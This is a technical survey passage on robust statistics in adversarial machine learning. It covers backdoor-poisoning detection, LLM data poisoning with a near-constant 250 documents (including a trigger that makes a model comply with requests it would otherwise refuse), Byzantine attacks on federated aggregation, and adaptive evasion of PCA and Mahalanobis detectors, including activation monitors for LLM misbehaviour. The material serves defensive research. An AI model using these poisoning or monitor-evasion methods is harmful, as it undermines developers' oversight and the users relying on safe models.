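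Their theoretical guarantee requires a larger gap between clean and poisoned examples when the poison is rarer. If both groups have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, removing the extreme points along the first component works reliably when the group means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share. This distance is about 11σ for 5% poison, 24σ for 1% and 77σ for 0.1%. The method may succeed with a smaller gap, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

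### Robust covariance and hidden poison

The first principal component may also point along a direction where the clean images vary a lot. Suppose the clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the attacker's images, 2% of the total, lie 10 units away in the second direction. They raise the variance there to only about 2.9, so the first principal component still points along the first direction and doesn't reveal them.

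SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this by using a robust estimate of the covariance to rescale the data so that the clean images have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variance is then about 1 in the first direction and 2.9 in the second, which makes the poison easier to detect. The ordinary covariance would hide the poison again, because the defender would also divide by the poisoned variance of 2.9.

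SPECTRE does not work against every attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on DOORPING, an attack on small synthetic training sets that summarise larger ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images on a dataset of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%. Synthetic images are an unusual setting, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary training sets.

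Spectral signatures failed in a more ordinary setting. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with no visible trigger and labels that look correct. It tested the defence on 100 poisoned images hidden among 800 and specified which class contained them. The defence flagged about 135 images for each pair of classes, but it found no poisoned images for most pairs and about half of them for one. The poisoned and clean images hardly differed in the network's representations.

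Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, showed that an attacker can deliberately keep poisoned examples from separating from clean ones in a network's latent space. They first confirmed that the two separate in a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed attacks that discourage the network from relying too heavily on the trigger and that vary how the trigger appears. Defences that depend on the separation performed poorly against these attacks.

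A better statistical method cannot fully solve this problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoor examples is a well-defined task only under assumptions about the data or the attack. A pixel that always occurs with the label "bird" could be a trigger or a genuine feature of birds, and it is impossible to tell which from the training set alone. Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

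### A fixed number of documents

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger training sets did not protect against the backdoors they tested, because an attacker needed a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed percentage of the text.

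The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran every setting three times, training 72 models in total.

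With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

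Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Here the trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

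Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. A quality filter might detect documents full of gibberish, though it would have more trouble detecting a trigger followed by fluent German.

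Getting 250 documents into a training set is probably not hard. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60.

The finding shows that guarantees based on the contaminated fraction ε can hold even when a poisoning attack succeeds. For the largest model, ε was 0.0000016. At that level, false values can move the median of normally distributed data by only about 0.000002 standard deviations, and Sever's bound on the average gradient is also tiny. But these guarantees concern averages over ordinary data. A model can have nearly the lowest possible average loss on ordinary text and still fail whenever the trigger appears, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

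Detection also gets harder. If the condition for spectral signatures applied to this model, the poisoned and clean groups would have to lie about 1,900 standard deviations apart to meet it. A filter that discards the most suspicious 1% of the text would remove 2.6 billion tokens, and it would catch the 420,000 poisoned ones only if they ranked in that 1%.

Guarantees based on the number of poisoned examples do not have this gap, but they require a lot of resources. To certify a majority vote against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need more than 500 separate language models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text.

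Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can survive defences that work only on the data. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists defences that act during training and others that examine or repair the finished model.

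*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents MB-Defense, a method for repairing a poisoned model. The defender plants a second backdoor, merges it with the attacker's and trains the model to drop both. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method also worked when the trigger was a natural phrase in the user's request. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1.4 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's 57.8%. According to the survey, defences for finished models generally need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data, so they too depend on data that the attacker has not reached.

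## Do medians protect training that is shared among many machines?

Medians protect shared training against extreme values, but an attacker can still steer it with values that look ordinary. In one test on small photographs, an attack by 20% of the machines cut a model's accuracy by 45% under a trimmed mean, a close relative of the median, and by 28% under plain averaging. Such attacks are hard to detect because the values from honest machines also vary at random. Later defences reduce this random variation, but they help less when the machines hold different kinds of data, because the variation then comes from the data rather than from chance.

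### One round with five machines

In shared training, a server sends a model's current weights to many machines. Each machine computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends it back. The server combines the gradients into one, moves the weights a small step against it to reduce the loss, and starts the next round. In federated learning, the machines belong to the data's owners, such as hospitals or phone users. The data never leave those machines, so the server cannot inspect the training examples for poison.

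Researchers call a machine Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether because of a fault or an attack. They usually assume that compromised machines know the training algorithm and everyone's data, and that they work together. If the server averages the gradients, one such machine can move the result as far as it likes. Three common replacements for the average are:

- **Coordinate-wise median:** the server takes the median of each coordinate separately.
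- **Trimmed mean:** in each coordinate, the server drops a fixed share of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. The share must be at least as large as the share of compromised machines.
- **Krum:** the server uses the gradient of a single machine. With N machines, of which q may be compromised, it gives each gradient a score, the sum of its squared distances to the N − q − 2 nearest others. It picks the gradient with the lowest score.

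Suppose four honest machines send the gradients (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 1), whose mean is (2, 2), and a compromised machine sends (−18, 12). The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values in each coordinate. For each gradient, Krum adds up the distances to the two nearest other gradients.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−2, 4) | 4.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 2) | 1.0 |
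| Trimmed mean | (1.33, 2.33) | 0.7 |
| Krum | (1, 2) | 1.0 |

The average would move the first weight in the wrong direction, while the other three rules would move both weights in the right direction. If the compromised machine sent (−1,800, 1,200) instead, only the average would change.

### What theory guarantees

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved how close training gets to the best weights when the server uses a median or a trimmed mean. Suppose each of N machines holds n examples, and a fraction ε of the machines is compromised. With high probability, and after enough rounds, the error under the trimmed mean is at most of order

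ε/√n + 1/√(nN).

The median adds a third term, 1/n, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. These expressions leave out logarithmic factors and the number of weights.

The first term is the error caused by the attacker. It shrinks as each machine holds more data, because honest gradients then agree more closely and false ones can move the median less. The second term is the error due to chance. With 100 machines, 10,000 examples on each and 10% of the machines compromised, both terms are 0.001 and the median's extra term is 0.0001. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a smaller error than the first two terms, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

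The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every honest machine draws its examples independently from the same distribution.
- The average loss is smooth and strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction. For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, the theory promises only that the gradient becomes small in at least one round.
- For the median, the gradients have limited variance and skewness. For the trimmed mean, extreme gradients must also be rare.
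- For the median, the number of machines must be large compared with the number of weights, d. The sum of ε, √(d log(…)/(N(1 − ε))) and a term for skewness must stay below one half.

The last condition rules out most neural networks. A network with a million weights would need more than four million machines, even ignoring the logarithm. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. Under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules must grow with the square root of d, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

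In practice, the median and the trimmed mean worked well against a simple attack. Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and falsified the labels on two of them, changing each digit y to 9 − y. This reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier trained by averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. However, the two machines still followed the training procedure on their bad data, and nobody chose their gradients to distort the median.

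### Large changes to one weight, small changes to all

Honest machines compute different gradients because each uses a limited random sample of examples. These differences add up to a large distance when a model has many weights. If a model has a million weights and each coordinate of an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 1, two honest gradients are about √2,000,000, or 1,414, apart.

Here, a distance-based rule such as Krum can fail to reject a gradient with a large error. A gradient that equals the honest mean in every coordinate but one, where it is off by 1,000, also lies about 1,414 units from each honest gradient, so its distance looks normal. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) exploited this weakness in an attack that they found strongly effective on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs.

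A coordinate-wise median would resist that attack, because a value 1,000 standard deviations out is an obvious outlier in its coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly to select N − 2q gradients and then, in each coordinate, averages the N − 4q values closest to the median. Bulyan needs at least 4q + 3 machines.

An attacker can spread the same distance over all the weights instead. A shift of one standard deviation in each of a million coordinates also has a length of 1,000, but no single value stands out. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, tested such shifts on a network with about a million weights. The attacker didn't need to see anyone else's data, because the compromised machines' own data showed how much honest gradients vary. (In their tests, the machines sent updated weights instead of gradients, which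 makes no difference to the argument.)

The table gives CIFAR-10 results when 20% of the machines shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%, so the reported losses must be relative. The last column applies them to that figure.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean, keeping values near the median | 45% | 33% |
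| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because the false values shifted it least. If a fifth of the values are one standard deviation too high, the mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The trimmed mean in this test kept roughly the 60% of values closest to the median. For normally distributed data, that includes all the false values but only about half of those from honest machines, and the ones it drops are mostly low. The trimmed mean therefore rises by about 0.5 standard deviations. Krum selects a compromised machine's weights as its result, so that result is a full standard deviation too high.

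Another experiment by Baruch and colleagues supports this explanation. They shifted the weights from every machine, with no defence. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations reduced accuracy to 28.4%, and a shift of 1 reduced it to 20.9%, close to the figures for the trimmed mean and Krum.

Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because false gradients can survive its first stage and then make up a larger share of the gradients in the second. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with 5% of the machines compromised. Baruch and colleagues did not test the coordinate-wise median. According to the formula for the median's largest shift, it can move by 0.32 standard deviations if 20% of the values are false, more than the mean moves here but less than the trimmed mean does.

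The five-machine example shows the same reversal. If the compromised machine sends (1, 1), the same values as one of the honest machines, the mean moves to (1.8, 1.8), only 0.3 from the honest mean. The trimmed mean is 0.9 away, and the median and Krum both give (1, 1), which is 1.4 away. But the server can't go back to averaging, because the attacker could then send extreme values again.

### Why a small error can reverse the direction

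The guarantees for these rules limit the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argued that distance is the wrong measure, because training makes progress only if the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, with a positive inner product. As the model approaches its best weights, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the random differences between machines remain, so a small error of fixed size can reverse the direction of the combined gradient.

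In an example with a single weight, three honest machines send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. If two compromised machines send −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1. An honest machine sent that value, but it moves the weight in the opposite direction from the honest mean.

Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen to the median when just under half of the machines are compromised and the true gradient is small enough. With 12 of 25 machines compromised, it can happen whenever every coordinate of the true gradient is below 0.29 standard deviations of the honest values. Every successful training run eventually reaches that point unless the noise shrinks along with the gradient.

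In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, 12 were compromised when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum. The compromised machines sent the mean of the honest machines' gradients with its sign reversed, scaled to various lengths. Training failed under the median when the reversed gradients were long and under Krum when they were short. Training under the median stalled even when the compromised machines sent only zeros.

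In practice, the attack works in far more cases than their proof for Krum covers. For reversed gradients a tenth as long as the honest mean, the proof requires more than 884 honest machines, yet the attack succeeded with 14. However, nearly half of the machines in these tests were compromised, which is close to the limit for both rules. The median looked better in the earlier experiments of Yin and colleagues, which used wrong labels. This is partly because wrong labels, as Xie and colleagues point out, probably produce false values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects partly cancel.

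### How the shift accumulates

These attacks rely on many rounds. The server takes only a small step each round, so a small error in one round's gradient hardly changes the model, but the errors add up if they always point the same way.

How far they add up depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the true gradient for one weight is λ times its distance from the best value, so a larger λ means a sharper curve. If the attack always adds a bias of b to the combined gradient, the weight stops moving where the two cancel, at a distance of b/λ from the best value. With b = 0.5, that distance is 0.5 units when λ = 1 but 50 units when λ = 0.01, because the honest gradients are small where the loss is nearly flat. The bound of Yin and colleagues also divides by λ.

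An attacker in shared training can repeat the same small shift in every round, whereas the attacker who slowly poisoned the network monitor had to keep increasing his traffic.

### Momentum and clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi defend against these attacks by adding momentum to training, which reduces the noise that hides a false gradient, and clipping, which limits how much any one machine can contribute.

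With momentum, each machine sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. In every round, it multiplies the old average by β, such as 0.9, and adds 1 − β times the new gradient. If the noise is independent between rounds, averaging multiplies the noise's variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9, this factor is 1/19, so the standard deviation falls to 23% of its former value. An attacker who wants to stay within the spread of the honest machines' values has to shrink his shift in the same proportion, and the final displacement b/λ shrinks with it. A larger β leaves less noise to hide a shift in, but makes the average slower to follow the current gradient.

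In clipping, the server keeps a reference point, such as the previous round's result. It subtracts this point from each machine's vector, shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, and adds the average of the resulting differences to the reference point.

Suppose the reference point in the five-machine example is (2, 2) and τ is 3. The honest gradients all lie within 3 units of it, so the server leaves them unchanged. The compromised machine's (−18, 12) lies 22 units away, so the server shortens its difference from the reference point to 3 units. The result is (1.46, 2.27), which is 0.6 from the honest mean and closer than any of the other rules came. If the compromised machine sends (1, 1), the server shortens nothing and the result is (1.8, 1.8), the same as the mean. Clipping therefore does about as well as averaging against hidden shifts and limits the damage from large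 ones. However, the example favors clipping because the reference point is the honest mean.

A false result in one round also shifts the reference point for the next. As long as the server doesn't clip any honest vectors, their average pulls the result back. If c is the current shift of the reference point and the honest mean stays the same, the new shift is at most ε(c + τ), so it never exceeds

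ετ/(1 − ε).

This limit has the same form as the one Kloft and Laskov found for an anomaly detector that keeps updating its mean. With 20% of the machines compromised, the shift stays below τ/4. Momentum also helps because it brings honest vectors closer together, so the server can choose a smaller τ without clipping them.

### When honest machines hold different data

Momentum averages out noise that changes from round to round, but not the differences that persist because the machines hold different data. Those differences can make a median fail even if every machine is honest.

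Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and only four of them treat patients with a certain rare disease. For a weight that matters only for this disease, those four send a gradient of 1 and the other six send 0. The mean is 0.4, so averaging would train the weight. The median is 0 in every round, so the model never learns to recognise the disease. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end gives 0.33, but one that drops four at each end also gives 0. Krum uses only one hospital's gradient.

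More data on each machine doesn't solve this. Suppose the best value of some weight is 0 for three hospitals, 5 for a fourth and 10 for a fifth, and all five losses curve equally. Averaging leads to 3, the mean of these values. The median leads to 0, and the last two hospitals have no effect on the result. If they served a different population from the others, the shared model would suit that population badly.

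Attacks are also easier when the machines hold different data, because the honest gradients disagree more, which makes a false one harder to detect. Baruch and colleagues note that private data from different distributions violate the basic assumption behind all the defences they studied. The guarantee of Yin and colleagues does not apply either, since it requires every honest machine to sample from the same distribution.

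One remedy is to mix the gradients before applying a robust rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, includes four steps that can be run before the rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each gradient with an average of those closest to it. Bucketing, which *ByzFL* credits to Karimireddy and colleagues, averages the gradients from small random groups of machines. The other two steps clip the gradients, one with a fixed limit and one with a limit that adapts to the data.

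Bucketing can keep the rare disease from being lost in the median. Suppose the server divides the ten hospitals into random pairs, averages each pair and takes the median of the five averages. The median is 0 only if the four hospitals with the disease are paired with each other, which happens in about 5% of cases. Otherwise it is 0.5, close to the true mean of 0.4. However, bucketing gives less protection, because one compromised hospital can corrupt the average of its pair. The median of five averages withstands only two false values, compared with four for the median of ten separate values.

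### How many machines an attacker can compromise

The attack papers assume the attacker controls between 5% and 48% of the machines. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that realistic shares are far smaller. If a million phones take part in training, an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 of them to control 20%.

Hidden attacks are much weaker when only a small share of phones is compromised. If the share is 0.1%, false values can move a median by only about 0.001 standard deviations. If the server picks 100 random phones each round, about one round in ten includes a compromised phone, and usually only one. That phone can move the median by about 0.013 standard deviations. With plain averaging, it could still do unlimited damage in that round, so the server needs at least a limit on the size of each contribution. A small share protects less against backdoors, which need few poisoned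 examples.

The argument doesn't carry over to hospitals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that the federations in FLamby, a benchmark of seven real medical datasets, have two to six members, whereas standard tests of robust rules simulate 20 to 100 members. In a federation as small as FLamby's, one compromised member is at least a sixth of the total.

To withstand one compromised member, a median needs at least three members, Krum needs five and Bulyan needs seven. No federation in that benchmark is large enough for Bulyan. With only two members, no rule can identify the compromised one from the gradients alone.

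### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A rule that survives a published attack may fail if the attacker changes the attack's strength. Krum resisted Xie and colleagues' reversed gradients when they were long but failed when they were short, so a test with only long ones would have made it look safe. An attacker can change the strength of both 2019 attacks, small shifts and reversed gradients, so *ByzFL* includes adaptive versions of both that adjust it.

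In the framework, the aggregation rule is also only one part of a defence. Its example combines nearest-neighbour mixing with MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several gradients that lie close to others instead of picking one. Such combinations address the main weakness that the 2019 attacks exposed, which is how much the honest machines' gradients differ from one another. A median or Krum alone does not reduce these differences.

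Yin and colleagues proved that the error is at least of order ε/√n under any algorithm, so no defense can completely remove an adaptive attacker's influence. This error shrinks with more data only if the honest machines sample the same distribution. If they don't, a compromised hospital can send the same gradients as an honest hospital with unusual patients, and a server that rejects those gradients will also reject the honest hospital's.

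## Does a robust fit stop inputs crafted after training?

A robust fit does not stop inputs crafted after training. It protects the normal subspace from bad training data, but even with a perfect fit, an attack can move in directions that leave little or no residual. Detectors that catch nearly every attack from someone unaware of them often fail against someone who plans for them. Taking the median of a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input can give a provable defence, but the proof covers only small changes to the input.

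### The blind spot of a residual detector

Yuan and Wu (2022), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, present robust PCA as a remedy for corrupted training data and treat evasion as a separate problem. The geometry of a residual detector shows why robust PCA doesn't also solve evasion.

Let Q be the detector's threshold on the squared length of the residual. Suppose an attack moves a measurement s units in some direction, and a share r of that length lies outside the normal subspace. The attack then adds a residual of length rs. Ignoring ordinary noise, the detector stays silent as long as (rs)² ≤ Q, which means up to a size of

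s = √Q/r.

The table applies this to a threshold of Q = 9.

| Share r outside the subspace | Largest silent attack | With Q = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √Q | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5√Q | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 10√Q | 30 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Poisoning enlarges the blind spot by lowering r or raising Q, and a robust fit limits both effects. In the earlier example with ten points, the mean and standard deviation gave a threshold of about 42 on the residual's length, while the median and MAD gave about 2.5. An attack with r = 0.4 would go undetected up to 105 units under the first threshold and about 6 under the second. But no fit can eliminate the case in the last row of the table.

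Accidental anomalies rarely fall into this blind spot, but an attacker can choose a direction that does. With 49 links and four components, a random direction typically has an r of about 0.96, so an anomaly along it is almost as easy to detect as one that lies wholly outside the subspace.

The attacker can also disguise an anomaly by adding to it. In the earlier two-link example, normal traffic followed the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a measurement (5, 10) above the mean had a residual of length 5. If the attacker adds 3.4 units of harmless traffic to the first link, the measurement becomes (8.4, 10) and the residual shrinks to 2.96, just below the limit of 3. Yuan and Wu describe the same effect in autoencoders, where small changes to an anomaly can reduce its reconstruction error.

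Ordinary noise makes the limit vary. With Q = 9 and r = 0.4, the limit is 7.5 without noise. A genuine residual of length 1 lowers it to 5 if it points the same way as the attack's residual, and raises it to 10 if it points the opposite way. An attacker who can watch the traffic can wait for a moment when the limit is higher.

The score distance can catch attacks that leave no residual, but only if they are large relative to the normal spread within the subspace. If traffic along a component has a standard deviation of 10 and the cutoff is three standard deviations, an attack of up to 30 units in that direction can go undetected.

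### PCA detectors of adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten proposed detectors of adversarial images and defeated all ten when they designed the attack with the detector in mind. Three of the detectors used PCA. Nobody had poisoned the training data, so the failures did not come from a corrupted fit.

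The first PCA method, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, looks for unusually large values on the last principal components, where natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST's handwritten digits against an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in genuine MNIST images. The last 74 of the 784 components therefore carry almost no variance, and a typical attack disturbs them by changing the border. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the method found no difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, it failed when Carlini and Wagner changed only the leading components, so that r, as used above, was zero.

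The second method, by Bhagoji and colleagues, discards the later components and trains a classifier on the rest, so an attacker cannot use the discarded ones. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The one with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring changes nearly three times as large as the one with all 784. But almost any convolutional network, the standard type for images, was harder to fool than the 25-component classifier, even without a defence. Adding the PCA step to a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

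The third method, by Li and Li, applies PCA to the values that a network computes in its inner layers. It runs several detectors in sequence and rejects an image if any of them flags it. Li and Li reported that the first detector caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested the method with a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the defence. On MNIST, the first detector caught only 62% of the attack images and falsely flagged 37% of genuine ones. The full sequence falsely flagged 92% of genuine images.

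The most resistant of the ten methods runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers disagree. It does not use PCA. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about the method needed changes about five times as large, but these were still too small for a person to notice.

### Distances inside newer models

Many recent detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the residual and the score distance into one number. For a point x, it is

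D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix. It divides the deviation along each principal component by the standard deviation there. A movement of 10 units therefore counts as 10 along a component with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 1 along a component with a standard deviation of 10. If the data vary in every direction, no direction is silent at all sizes, but an attacker has most room where the genuine data vary most.

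Researchers apply this distance to a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the second-to-last layer's activations over all the tokens of a request. It then measures the distance from this average to the mean of known safe requests and to the mean of known unsafe ones, and flags the request as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a threshold.

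*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the distance separately in each layer, using trusted examples as the reference. It also tests a version that measures distance only along the top principal components. This version ignores any change outside those components, which is the only kind of change a residual detector measures.

These detectors can work well on known problems. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites the MAAD benchmark, in which the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of language-model failure. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) reports that both this distance and PCA reliably detected harmful behaviour in the activations of Llama 2, an open language model. It also reports that the distance achieved perfect recall even in a "detection aware" scenario. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector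 catches, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the false alarm rate as well.

An adaptive attacker can reverse such results. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied images with large, visible changes that a classifier still labels correctly with almost complete confidence. On CIFAR-10, a second network not used in the attack recognised only about 49% of the most heavily altered images. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of the altered images, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. But an attacker who accounted for the Mahalanobis detector evaded it and remained just as successful against the classifier.

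For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker who knows the detector can easily evade it at one fixed layer, but finds it much harder to evade across all layers at once. The attacker in this test controlled the model's training, so the result doesn't directly cover inputs crafted after training.

### Median filters for images

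A defender can also apply a median to the input itself. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it. Suppose the nine pixels in a window have the values 10, 12, 11, 13, 255, 12, 11, 10 and 12, where an attacker has set the middle one to 255. The filter replaces it with the median, 12, whereas the mean would be about 38. To set the median to an arbitrary value, the attacker has to control five of the nine pixels.

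This makes the filter suited to attacks that change a few pixels a lot. Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against 11 attacks that were not designed to get around it. With a two-by-two-pixel window, the classifier's accuracy rose from 2% to 77% on the attacked images and fell from 95% to 89% on ordinary images.

They then built a detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after filtering and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It also uses a filter that reduces the number of colours and, on colour images, a third filter that averages similar patches. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates of 4% and 5%.

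He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested these filters against an attacker who knows about them. They included the median filter in the model while searching for changes that would fool it, and succeeded on every image they tried. The table gives the average size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

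| Dataset | Window | Average change without the filter | Average change with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 1.38 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 0.214 | 0.205 |

The median filter therefore did not force the attacker to make larger changes, and the widest window made the attack easier, perhaps because it also blurs the strokes that distinguish digits. Carlini and Wagner had found the same for a filter that takes the mean of each window. Both filters apply the same operation to every image, so an attacker can look for changes that survive it. A median also offers little protection when all the pixels in a window change slightly in the same direction.

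He et al. also defeated a detector that combined the median filter with colour reduction. On CIFAR-10, their altered images had a lower average alarm score (0.168) than the originals (0.225).

Xu and colleagues replied with a stricter threshold and a different classifier on MNIST, and the attack succeeded on 68% of images. When they also limited the change in each pixel to 0.3, it succeeded on only 1%. But they applied this limit by clipping the attack's changes, and an attack designed to stay within the limit might do better. They also chose the cutoff for colour reduction at random, which lowered the success rate without a limit on the changes from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for several cutoffs at once. Many of the resulting images were unrecognisable, which would make the attack easier for a person to spot.

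### The median of many noisy outputs

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee against every sufficiently small change to an input. The defender makes many copies of the input, which an attacker may have shifted, and adds independent random noise that the attacker cannot choose to each copy. The defender then runs the model on all the copies and takes the median of the outputs.

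Chiang and colleagues used normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and considered changes with a total length below 0.36, or 1.44 standard deviations of the noise. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Take the 92.5th percentile of the outputs on noisy copies of the original input, and call it U. A noisy copy then has a 92.5% chance of giving an output of at most U.
2. The attack moves the centre of the noise by at most 1.44 standard deviations.
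3. For normal noise, such a shift can lower a probability of 92.5% to Φ(1.44 − 1.44) = 50%, but no further.
4. At least half of the outputs after the attack are therefore still at most U, so their median is too.

The same argument in the other direction gives a lower bound at the 7.5th percentile. In general, for noise with standard deviation σ and a change of length at most t, the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−t/σ) and Φ(t/σ) of the original outputs. This resembles the earlier bound for an attacker who can both delete and add values. In this example, it is as if the attacker could move up to 42.5% of the outputs from one side of the median to the other.

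Averaging the outputs gives a much weaker guarantee than taking their median when the range of possible outputs is wide. Suppose a model predicts a position between 0 and 1,000, and its outputs on the noisy copies are roughly normal around 500 with a standard deviation of 10. The bound for the median runs from about 486 to 514. The bound for the mean runs from 75 to 925, because it depends on the range of possible outputs and not on how tightly the actual outputs cluster. If that range is unlimited, the mean has no useful bound.

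Chiang and colleagues applied the method to object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. They took the median of each box coordinate separately and treated the label as another coordinate. With 2,000 noisy copies of each of 5,000 images, the average precision of the YOLOv3 detector fell from 48.7% to about 32% without any attack. Under attack, they could guarantee a precision of only about 4.2%.

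The true robustness may be much better than that guarantee. One known attack reduced the share of objects that the smoothed detector found by only 1.1%, though a stronger attack might do more damage. The method also has to run the model 2,000 times per image, and much of its accuracy depends on removing most of the noise before each run. Without that step, average precision was 9.5% and guaranteed precision was 0.4%.

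The guarantee covers very small changes. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.36 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.002, or half a step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The attacker could instead change a single value by 0.36. For a total change of 0.75, the bound would widen to the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. More noise would narrow it again but also make the objects harder to recognise.

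Median smoothing would do little for a residual detector. Moving a measurement by some distance changes the length of its residual by at most that distance, so the detector is already stable under small changes. An attack along the fitted subspace can be large and still pass, because moving in that direction doesn't change the residual.
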